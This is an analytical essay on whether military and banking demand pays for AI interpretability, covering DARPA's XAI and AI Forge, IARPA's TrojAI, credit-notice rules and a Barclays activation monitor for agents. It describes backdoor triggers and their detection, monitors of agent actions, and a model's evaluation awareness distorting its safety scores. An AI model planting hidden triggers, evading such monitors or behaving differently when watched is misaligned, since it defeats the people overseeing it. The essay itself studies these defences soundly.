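Several people who replied doubted the explanation. One wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major improvement in a model's capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The same person argued that a paper introducing a new technique is poor evidence that the technique is good, and that Hyena's value was still unproven. On this view, researchers like interpretability because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, unlike much other alignment research. It also looks more like ordinary machine learning, so managers and academics find it easier to judge.

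Others argued for a commercial motive that doesn't require the research to improve any product. They said interpretability teaches young researchers the skills of a machine-learning engineer, which can later get them well-paid jobs, and companies can use internships to find people to hire. Another participant found it implausible that Google DeepMind supports interpretability for this reason, but thought it might play some part in Anthropic's junior hiring. Companies may also fund safety work to attract talented staff or to look responsible to regulators.

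Indirect influence was harder to account for. The first circuits papers may have changed how many engineers think about neural networks and so helped them build better ones, even if no one can trace a particular improvement to the papers. One reply pointed out that this would be a strange reason for a company to fund the research, because its competitors can read the papers too. Companies usually spend too little on research whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves. The counterargument was that successful companies often make long-term investments with no measurable return for years.

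Critics also questioned the space comparison. Less than half of the budget for the Moon landings went on rockets, and NASA often adapted existing military designs rather than developing new ones for the army. Much of the motive was political, since the US wanted to impress neutral countries. The Moon programme would therefore be a better analogy for companies that fund interpretability to look responsible than for those that want a technical advantage.

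Since 2024, the evidence that interpretability can improve products has become stronger, for example through Goodfire's work on hallucinations. In September 2026, the non-profit laboratory Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data and software to predict how training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire then traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved the model's improved abilities. Anthropic similarly traced Claude Opus 4.6's unwanted Russian answers to faulty data. A company would want to fix such problems even if it were not concerned about catastrophic risks.

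It is less clear whether interpretability did better than the alternatives. Halving hallucinations is useful, but an engineer who spent the same effort on better training data might have done as well. The comparisons between SAEs and linear probes suggest that alternatives will fairly often match interpretability. The doubts expressed in 2024 were about major improvements that would not have happened without interpretability, and none of these examples is clearly one.

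OpenAI's terms for Goodfire show why safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. The same analysis of a training run could reveal that a model is learning to deceive its developers, or that it is learning more slowly than it should. Some work fits a safety motive better. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's perfect score for good behaviour got worse, a result that doesn't obviously help to sell the model. But a company might also fund such work to gain a reputation for honesty.

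## Military demand, from explainable-AI research to AI Forge

The US military was funding research on explaining AI years before Goodfire existed. DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), in August of that year and ran the programme from 2017 to 2021. According to the official description, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency expected soldiers to work with autonomous AI systems and thought they would need explanations to manage these systems and trust them to the right degree. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017), who managed the programme, listed finance and the military, the two rich customers in the funding argument, among six fields that needed explainable AI.

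XAI covered much more than the study of circuits and features. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to follow up a computer's recommendation, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. DARPA wanted such people to know why a system did something and when it was likely to fail. Some teams changed neural networks to make them learn features that were easier to understand. Others used more structured models, or treated a network as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour.

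Charles River Analytics led one of the projects closest to mechanistic interpretability. Its method looked inside a trained network for user-defined concepts, added or removed them, and recorded how the network's behaviour changed. It then built a causal model from the results and presented the model to the user as a story. *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reports that the team's four-year contract was worth close to $8 million. If each of the programme's twelve teams had received that much, the total would have been about $96 million, but the contracts probably varied in size.

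The teams had to show that their explanations helped people. In the planned experiments, users worked with full explanations, partial ones or none, or with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Researchers measured the users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. A team at Oregon State University, for example, showed 124 people an AI playing a simple strategy game. Those who saw both a saliency map and a chart of the AI's predicted rewards understood the AI significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Neither explanation was enough by itself. In some situations, though, the people who saw both were the worst at predicting the AI's next move.

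Gunning and three colleagues reached similar conclusions in a 2021 retrospective on the programme, whose studies had involved about 12,700 people. Users preferred decisions with explanations, but the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's account of its work in the programme, reports that many agents that had seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and could not usefully be explained.

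These experiments are good evidence that some users benefit from explanations, but weaker evidence that the explanations accurately describe how the system works, because a convincing but false explanation could also raise satisfaction and trust. Researchers are more likely to detect a false explanation if they ask users to predict what the system will do next, though only in the situations they test.

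### TrojAI and hidden triggers

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a narrower programme to detect hidden triggers in trained networks. Someone who tampers with a network's training can plant a trigger that makes it misbehave. For example, a yellow sticker might make it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while it classifies all other signs correctly. The first round gave teams 1,000 image classifiers trained on pictures of invented traffic signs. Half contained a trigger, and the teams had to build a detector that would work on networks they had not seen.

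One common method, trigger inversion, searches for a small change to the input that turns almost any image into a chosen class t. If x is an image, p a pattern and m a mask that determines where the pattern replaces the image, the method minimises

Σₓ loss(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ Σ m

where f is the network and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The analyst repeats this for every class. If nine pixels are enough to turn most signs into a speed limit, while every other class takes several hundred, the speed-limit class is suspicious. Clean networks complicate the search because they often have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. Another method looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and tampered networks.

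TrojAI was probably closer to mechanistic interpretability than most of XAI, since researchers were given the weights and had to find what was hidden in them. But a detector only has to give the right answer, so one trained on 1,000 example networks may be unable to explain any of them. It may also fail if an enemy uses an unfamiliar kind of trigger. The approach is also hard to extend to the models that armies are now buying, because nobody could train 1,000 versions of a leading language model as examples.

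### What military rules ask for

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The principle mentions auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An engineer could satisfy most of it by keeping good records of the training data and tests, without identifying any circuits inside the network.

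Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive applies the ethical principles to weapons that contain AI, but neither document defines understanding in terms of a network's internal computations.

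A strict official could argue that nobody has an appropriate understanding of a network whose mechanisms are unknown. The rules allow that reading but don't require it. The directive also doesn't cover most of the other ways an army might use a language model, such as summarising reports.

The UK's Ministry of Defence is more open about the problem. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. But the ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and says it must be able to audit either the systems or their outputs. A British commander could therefore use a network that nobody can fully explain, if its outputs satisfy the people accountable for it.

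So the rules in both countries create demand for testing and documentation, and only indirectly for interpretability. An army might still want to understand a model's internal mechanisms because testing had failed or because it expected an enemy to exploit gaps in the testing.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government came close to endorsing the funding argument's claim that people cannot rely on systems they don't understand. It wrote that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control (keeping AI systems within the limits people set) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks). DARPA was to work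 with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

The organisers of the resulting programme, AI Forge, held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that followed in June, sets out 15 research challenges, five of them on interpretability.

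In the first, DARPA asks for causal explanations that let operators predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour. It objects that many existing methods show only that a feature "mattered". It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress and how their logic changes during operation. Activation patching can already help identify the causes of some decisions, but predicting behaviour under stress is much harder. Researchers used careful causal experiments to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects, yet the simple account of that circuit failed when the second name was repeated. A military system would also meet unfamiliar inputs, including some chosen by an enemy.

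The other four challenges show how broadly DARPA uses the word interpretability:

- Finding the cause of a failure that develops over many steps, without access to the model's internals.
- Automating explanations for different users and kinds of data. DARPA warns that this could produce fluent but unfaithful accounts, a problem that natural language autoencoders already have.
- Explaining why an agent took a whole sequence of actions, including how it formed goals and used its memory.
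- Evaluating AI systems that do scientific research beyond what human experts can check.

Researchers could use mechanistic methods for some of these challenges, but the one on long failures explicitly excludes them, and the one on scientific research is mostly about evaluation. Therefore, not all of AI Forge's "interpretability" funding is for studying how networks compute.

### Small projects and no results yet

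Neither the report nor the later documents give a total budget for AI Forge. In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities about their research capabilities and described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to fund several such projects a year. Nearly 130 universities replied, according to the programme's web page, *AI Forge*.

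The first round offered less than the upper end of that range. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the application website, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project, which covers salaries and overheads but not computing. Each university could submit only one proposal, on one of the challenges, so an interpretability group might have to compete with colleagues working on control or robustness before DARPA saw its idea.

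If DARPA chose ten projects at the maximum price and divided them evenly among the three areas, interpretability would get about $5 million, roughly a thirtieth of what Goodfire raised in February. Ten is only a guess, but AI Forge would need a great many projects to match the private money.

In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. *AI Forge*, a listing in the grants directory Granted AI, gives 24 August as an application deadline. Projects last 12 months once contracts are in place, so the first round is unlikely to finish before the second half of 2027. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the next version is due around December 2026.

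DARPA says it created the programme because these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff" and private industry has left them underfunded and under-explored. This weakens the case that the market will pay for the research. In the announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge adds that the research needs both enormous computing resources and deep work on military problems. He thinks that neither companies nor universities can easily do this alone.

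An agency starting a programme has an interest in saying that nobody else is doing the work. The complaint also covers all 15 challenges, and investors put $150 million into Goodfire four months before the report came out. But the eight companies at the workshop helped choose the problems, and DARPA says everyone there reached a consensus on them. If armies were already paying well for causal explanations, DARPA would have less reason to subsidise the research.

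DARPA hopes to change this by taking on the early risk, so that companies will invest later. It also offers them credibility with national-security customers and some influence over how the government will verify AI. Both could be valuable to a company seeking defence contracts, even if its customers never ask how a model's circuits work.

### Building in logic

The military can also seek assurance without analysing existing networks. DARPA's *CLARA* programme, which opened for applications in February 2026, funds systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer draws conclusions from explicit rules. Each project can receive up to $2 million. DARPA thinks the usual approach, attaching a reasoning tool to a large language model, gives only limited assurance. It wants machine learning and automated reasoning closely integrated from the start, with proofs that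 people can follow.

For example, a system for planning supply routes might use a neural network to estimate from aerial photographs that a bridge has a 90% chance of being intact. If a logical rule requires at least a 95% chance for every bridge on a route, the system rejects any route that crosses this one. An officer can read the rule and check that the system applied it correctly. But this check doesn't show that the network's 90% estimate was sensible. CLARA's approach could reduce the number of decisions that depend on opaque computations, but the rest might still require interpretability.

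A military need for assurance is therefore not automatically a reason to fund mechanistic interpretability. XAI had also funded more structured models as an alternative to explaining ordinary networks.

### What the military spends on AI itself

In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The following year it asked for much more. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure of its own, a programme that had received nothing in the two previous years, as the news site Defence Blog reported. The total defence request for that year was $1,450 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since 2025.)

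| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One AI Forge project in the first round | Up to $1.5 million |
| One CLARA project | Up to $2 million |
| Charles River Analytics' XAI contract | Close to $8 million over four years |
| One of the 2025 contracts with AI companies | Up to $200 million |
| Military AI infrastructure, requested for 2027 | $4.2 billion |
| All US defence, requested for 2027 | $1,450 billion |

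The maximum value of one company's contract would pay for a first-round AI Forge project at each of the 129 institutions, with more than $6 million left over. The comparison is rough, since the company may be paid less than the maximum and research normally costs less than buying equipment. Still, the military was willing to commit large sums to models that their developers could not fully explain.

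In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, warned that if AI systems were unpredictable in ways that could do serious harm, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. The contracts are evidence against a simple version of that prediction. They don't refute it for the most dangerous uses, because an army can buy a language model for planning and paperwork without trusting it to choose targets.

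### A preference for interpretable systems

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* starts from the commission's warning and proposes using the government's buying power. Agencies that buy advanced AI for high-stakes work would prefer more interpretable systems, and could count a lack of understanding of how a system works as part of its cost.

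Suppose one system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $12 million. The agency estimates that faults nobody can diagnose will cost it another $4 million with the first system and $1 million with the second. If it compared only prices, it would buy the first. Adding the expected cost of faults brings the totals to $14 million and $13 million, so it would buy the second, and that system's supplier would earn a return on its interpretability research.

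It is hard to know where the $4 million and $1 million figures come from. The Federation of American Scientists admits that its proposal needs a ranking of systems by interpretability, which doesn't exist, and suggests that standards for measuring interpretability may be premature. Automated explanations of sparse autoencoder entries scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones, so a bad ranking could be worse than none: a supplier might win a contract with thousands of plausible labels that reveal nothing about how its model works.

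A preference based on results would be safer. An agency could test each supplier's tools on a model with a hidden flaw, as TrojAI did, and see which tools found it. The memo also suggests advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets a set standard. The funding argument depends on there already being a paying customer, and such a promise would create one.

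### Whether the research will be public

The first round of AI Forge is limited to fundamental research, and teams should release what they produce under permissive open-source licences, so anyone could use a good new method, including Goodfire, a bank or a foreign army. However, DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work, and military money could help the field less if the results stay secret.

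The limits on who can take part are stricter. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, so non-profits such as ARC and Transluce cannot. Companies and other partners may join as subcontractors if the organisers approve. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need permission to take part. This excludes much of the talent in a field with important teams in London and elsewhere.

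Open licences also don't oblige an army to reveal what it learns from using the tools. If a new method exposed a flaw in a targeting system, publishing the details could help an enemy exploit it. Even publishing a detector for hidden triggers can help an attacker, who can keep changing a trigger until the detector misses it. Outsiders might therefore see the methods and the successful demonstrations but few of the failures in real use, which researchers most need to improve the methods.

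Some people who work on AI safety welcome the programme anyway. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces Marge's letter to researchers, introduces the project as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. DARPA hypothesises that the research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A researcher who thinks armies are already adopting AI too quickly would have to decide whether better tools for checking the models justify faster adoption.

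## Financial demand, from model-risk rules to monitoring inside the model

Banks have several reasons to want explanations of their models. A wrong model can cost them money, supervisors inspect how they manage models, and the law requires lenders to give applicants their reasons for refusing credit. Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI in the risk department of the British bank Barclays, gave a commercial reason in a talk summarised in *Beyond the black box* (Bochman, 2026). He said that many AI pilot projects never reach production because organisations lack confidence in the models, and that leaders often blame poor explainability.

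Demand from banks supports the argument for funding mechanistic interpretability only if banks need the kind of explanation it provides. A rule might require the reasons for one decision, evidence that a model is sound, or knowledge of its internal mechanism. Banks can often meet the first two requirements without examining the model's activations.

### What US supervisors ask about models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7. It was the main US text on model risk, the danger that decisions based on a model's output will cause losses. In April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced it. They also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports.

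The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of model validation from 2011. Validators examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it still works as conditions change. If a model predicted that 2% of loans would default and 5% did, the comparison would reveal the error without anyone examining the model's internal structure. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed.

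All of this is evidence of soundness. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" only as one option for models whose theory is impractical to evaluate. Another option is to compare them with other models. A SHAP analysis would presumably count as an interpretability measure.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to decide which controls are suitable. Recent mechanistic research mostly concerns language models, so the main US guidance on bank models currently creates almost no demand for it. That could change, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use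 of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Banks may also check models without being forced to. *Risk magazine* (2026) reported in February that a bank lobby group wanted SR 11-7 repealed, but that the banks' own heads of model risk did not, because they wanted consistent supervision. Some demand for validation therefore comes from inside the banks, though the guidance these managers were defending concerned whether models were sound, not how they worked internally.

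### The reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses someone credit must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation, as reproduced by BankersOnline, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, sets out what counts as a reason. The lender must name the factors it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" or "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

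The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This is easy with a scorecard, a simple model that gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose that a lender requires 53 points:

| Factor | Average applicant | This applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 20 | 10 |
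| Debt compared with income | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 42 | 20 |

The lender refuses the loan and gives payment record and debt as the reasons.

A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method such as SHAP. Suppose that a network also gives the average applicant 62 and this one 42. The lender can give it mixtures of the two applicants and record the scores:

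| Details taken from this applicant, with the rest average | Network's score |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Payment record | 54 |
| Debt | 56 |
| Time in job | 60 |
| Payment record and debt | 44 |
| Payment record and time in job | 52 |
| Debt and time in job | 54 |
| All three | 42 |

The bad payment record lowers the score by 8 points if the debt is average and by 12 if the debt is also high. The Shapley value averages this effect over every order in which the lender could swap in the applicant's details. The payment record comes before the debt in half of these orders and after it in the other half, so its value is −10, the average of −8 and −12. By the same reasoning, the debt gets −8, the average of −6 and −10. Time in the job gets −2 because it always lowers the score by 2 points. These are the same shortfalls as on the scorecard, so the applicant receives the same notice.

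The calculation uses eight of the network's outputs and none of its weights or activations. Any network with the same eight outputs would get the same attributions, however it worked inside. One network might combine debt and missed payments into a feature for financial distress, while another might compare the applicant with groups of past borrowers. The lender can state its reasons without knowing which of these methods its network uses.

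The notice also omits what would happen if the applicant had an average payment record, which the applicant would probably like to know. With nothing else changed, the scorecard would give 52 points and the lender would still refuse, but the network would give 54 and the applicant would get the loan.

An attribution method must be accurate to satisfy the rule. The commentary allows various methods but requires the stated reasons to describe the factors actually used. The regulation's appendix, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns lenders against merely ticking the closest reason on a standard form. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Shapley values depend on which applicant is treated as average, so different choices could lead to different stated reasons. Lenders therefore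 have a reason to pay for better attribution, but improving attribution is a much smaller project than reverse-engineering a network.

The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal the underlying rule, Regulation B. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed one group disproportionately. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to the notices to refused applicants.

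Lenders can still face claims of discrimination. The law firm Steptoe expects enforcement to shift to the states and private lawsuits, and mentions a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that was partly about the lender's AI models. A claim of disproportionate harm concerns results, so a lender worried about one would probably start by comparing approval rates between groups. It might also want to know whether its network has learned a proxy for race.

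### Europe and the Bank for International Settlements

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and make it transparent enough for lenders to interpret its output. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not require anyone to identify the mechanism inside the network.

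An amending law has given lenders more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, Paul Weiss, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring.

The most direct discussion of explainability is *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In it, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) give their own views, which are neither official BIS policy nor binding. They argue that regulators may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance if banks manage the risks properly, and that the amount of explanation should depend on what the model is for. According to a summary by the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch, an internal chatbot would need less explanation than a system that affects customers,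 and existing rules, strictly applied, would in effect ban the most advanced models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also doubt the available explanation methods. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, they note that explanations can misrepresent the model's decision, change drastically after small changes to the input, or fail on a wider population. There is also no ground truth to check them against, and the same is true of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

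The paper also suggests ways to limit the harm from a model that nobody can explain, which may weaken the case for funding better methods. If a model calculates how much capital a bank must hold against losses, regulators could restrict its use to certain kinds of risk or impose an output floor. If a standard formula gives €100 million and the floor is 70%, a bank whose AI model gives €50 million must still hold €70 million. The floor protects against a model that underestimates risk, whatever the cause, and costs far less than finding the cause.

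### Barclays and the credit-risk feature

Some people in banking want to look inside models even though no rule requires it. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied mechanistic methods to financial text. Shater heads AI and machine learning for risk at Barclays, according to Risk.net's profile page *Ariye Shater*. The paper gives their own views, not the bank's, but they wrote it as Barclays employees.

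They used GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2B. In one test, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely" and used the logit lens to compare its scores for "rise" and "fall" at each layer. "Fall" scored higher in the early layers and "rise" in the later ones. The logit lens works badly in early layers, so the change may be due more to the tool than to how the model reasons.

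For Gemma-2B, they used a dictionary of 16,384 entries from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. To label the entries, they strengthened one at a time while asking the model what the word "X" meant. When they strengthened entry 471, the model described credit risk.

They then asked the model to sort financial statements into five classes, from very positive to very negative, and compared its answers with human labels. Strengthening entry 471 had these effects:

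| Human label and model's answer | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive, answered correctly | 654 | 953 |
| Very positive, answered "somewhat positive" | 769 | 473 |
| Neutral, answered "somewhat positive" | 132 | 36 |

Of the very positive statements that the model put in either positive class, it classified 46% correctly without steering and 67% with steering. Tatsat and Shater report improvements in all five classes. The gain is substantial for a change to one number inside the model, but they compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, on a single prompt. A better prompt or a linear probe trained on the human labels might have done as well.

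The paper's other demonstrations are weaker. In one, the researchers wrote hypothetical sentences about loan applicants and measured what share of the active features concerned bias. "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan" scored 41%, and a neutral sentence about income and debt scored 25%. Such a tool might catch prejudiced wording in a loan officer's notes, but it would not catch a model that discriminates in neutral language.

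To reduce hallucinations, the researchers had the model look up documents whenever finance-related features made up less than 20% of the total activity. When asked for the deadline for filing Form 8-K, a company filing, the model answered four business days both with and without the documents, but it added details and a source when it had them. The features indicate whether the text is about finance, not whether it is true, so a confident false statement about bonds could activate them strongly.

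### Monitoring an agent before it acts

By 2026 Barclays' researchers had turned to studying agents, which may place trades or send clients' instructions that the bank may be unable to undo. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations just before each step. It estimates whether the agent needs a tool, such as a database or a risk calculator, and how risky its next action would be.

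They tested the method on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. At several layers, the monitor averages the activations over the last 32 tokens and passes the average through an SAE. It joins the resulting features into one long list z and calculates

p = σ(w·z + b)

where p is the probability that the agent needs a tool, w and b come from training, and σ converts any number into a probability. If w·z + b is 2.2, for example, p is about 0.9. If the agent is nevertheless about to answer without using a tool, the monitor could pause it for review. A second probe sorts actions into low, medium and high risk, and the bank could require a person's approval for the riskiest.

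The training data came from a public NVIDIA collection of agents' actions. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to label the risk of each action. Looking something up was mostly low-risk, creating or changing a record was medium-risk, and logging in to an account or sending messages outside was high-risk. The tool-need probe gave a stronger and more stable signal than the risk probe, which was more sensitive to a change of setting.

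An ordinary probe on the raw activations predicted better than one on SAE features. Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE because it lets an auditor see which labelled features led to a warning, whereas an ordinary probe gives only a score. This is useful in a bank, where people have to investigate warnings and justify decisions. But it depends on the labels being right. A language model wrote them, and that method has scored well even on random networks.

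The researchers also tested what the monitor relies on by deleting the most important features and checking whether the probe changed its prediction. They acknowledge that this does not show what makes the agent act, which would require changing the activations while the agent runs. The method is therefore more suited to raising alerts than to explaining the agent's decisions.

Simpler controls could prevent some of these failures. When the model requests a trade, the bank's software still has to execute it, so an ordinary permission check can stop the trade before it goes through. The internal monitor is more useful when the agent fails to make a request it should have made, because the permission check then has nothing to inspect.

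In *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, Mannix (2026) calls the monitor a "research setup", so it is evidence of serious interest but not of a product in daily use.

### Other financial research and who pays for it

Tatsat and Shater believed in 2025 that theirs was the first application of mechanistic interpretability in finance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) instead credits an earlier study of GPT-2's attention on a regulatory compliance task. It also describes SAE-FiRE, which selects SAE features from financial documents to predict when a company's earnings will surprise investors.

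Much of this work uses tools that AI companies have already paid for. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) used Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Barclays' researchers used the same collection in 2025 and public SAEs for both models in 2026. Barclays supports some interpretability work by paying its researchers' salaries, but applying free SAEs to bank data costs much less than developing the method and provides no funding to the laboratories that developed it.

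### Closed models, simple models and secrets

All of Barclays' published experiments used open models, which a bank can run on its own computers. A bank that uses a closed model through its developer's service only sends and receives text. It cannot train a probe or an SAE on the model's activations because it never sees them. Tatsat acknowledged in his talk that the methods are currently more practical for open models. The Federal Reserve accepts a similar limit for other purchased models. It recognises in its guidance that sellers may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to validate these products, partly by checking their results.

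A bank could ask the developer to run the monitor and pass on its warnings. The bank would then have to trust what the developer reports about its own product, unless an outside assessor could check it. The bank could instead switch to an open model, perhaps losing some capability. With closed models, any financial demand therefore goes to the developers, who would decide whether to spend the extra revenue on interpretability.

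For many regulated decisions, a bank may not need a neural network. A scorecard's points fully explain its total. Tatsat and Shater note that simple models can miss complicated relationships in the data, but the better predictions have to be worth the extra cost. Suppose a network would prevent 50 more defaults a year than a scorecard, and that each default costs $6,000. If validating and explaining the network cost more than $300,000 a year, the lender should keep the scorecard. A lender a hundred times larger would save $30 million a year and might well choose the network, but it could still use SHAP to write its notices.

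Simple models cannot replace a language model that summarises contracts or answers customers' questions, so banks have more reason to want interpretability in those uses. Yet US guidance sets the lowest expectations for interpretability there, because it excludes generative AI. The legal duty to give reasons is strongest in consumer lending, where banks can often use simple scorecards instead.

Unlike lenders, trading firms don't have to explain refusals to borrowers, and they can test a strategy on past prices before risking much money. They might still pay to find out what a model has learned about markets. Tatsat and Shater tried a version of this in 2025, using SAE features from news headlines to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. According to Bochman, they used about ten years of headlines and about 200 features, and Tatsat described the evidence as promising but early.

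If such a feature predicted prices reliably, publishing it would let competitors trade on it too, so a trading firm's lack of publications is poor evidence that it does no such research. But a firm that keeps its findings and methods secret adds nothing to what other researchers know, however much it spends.
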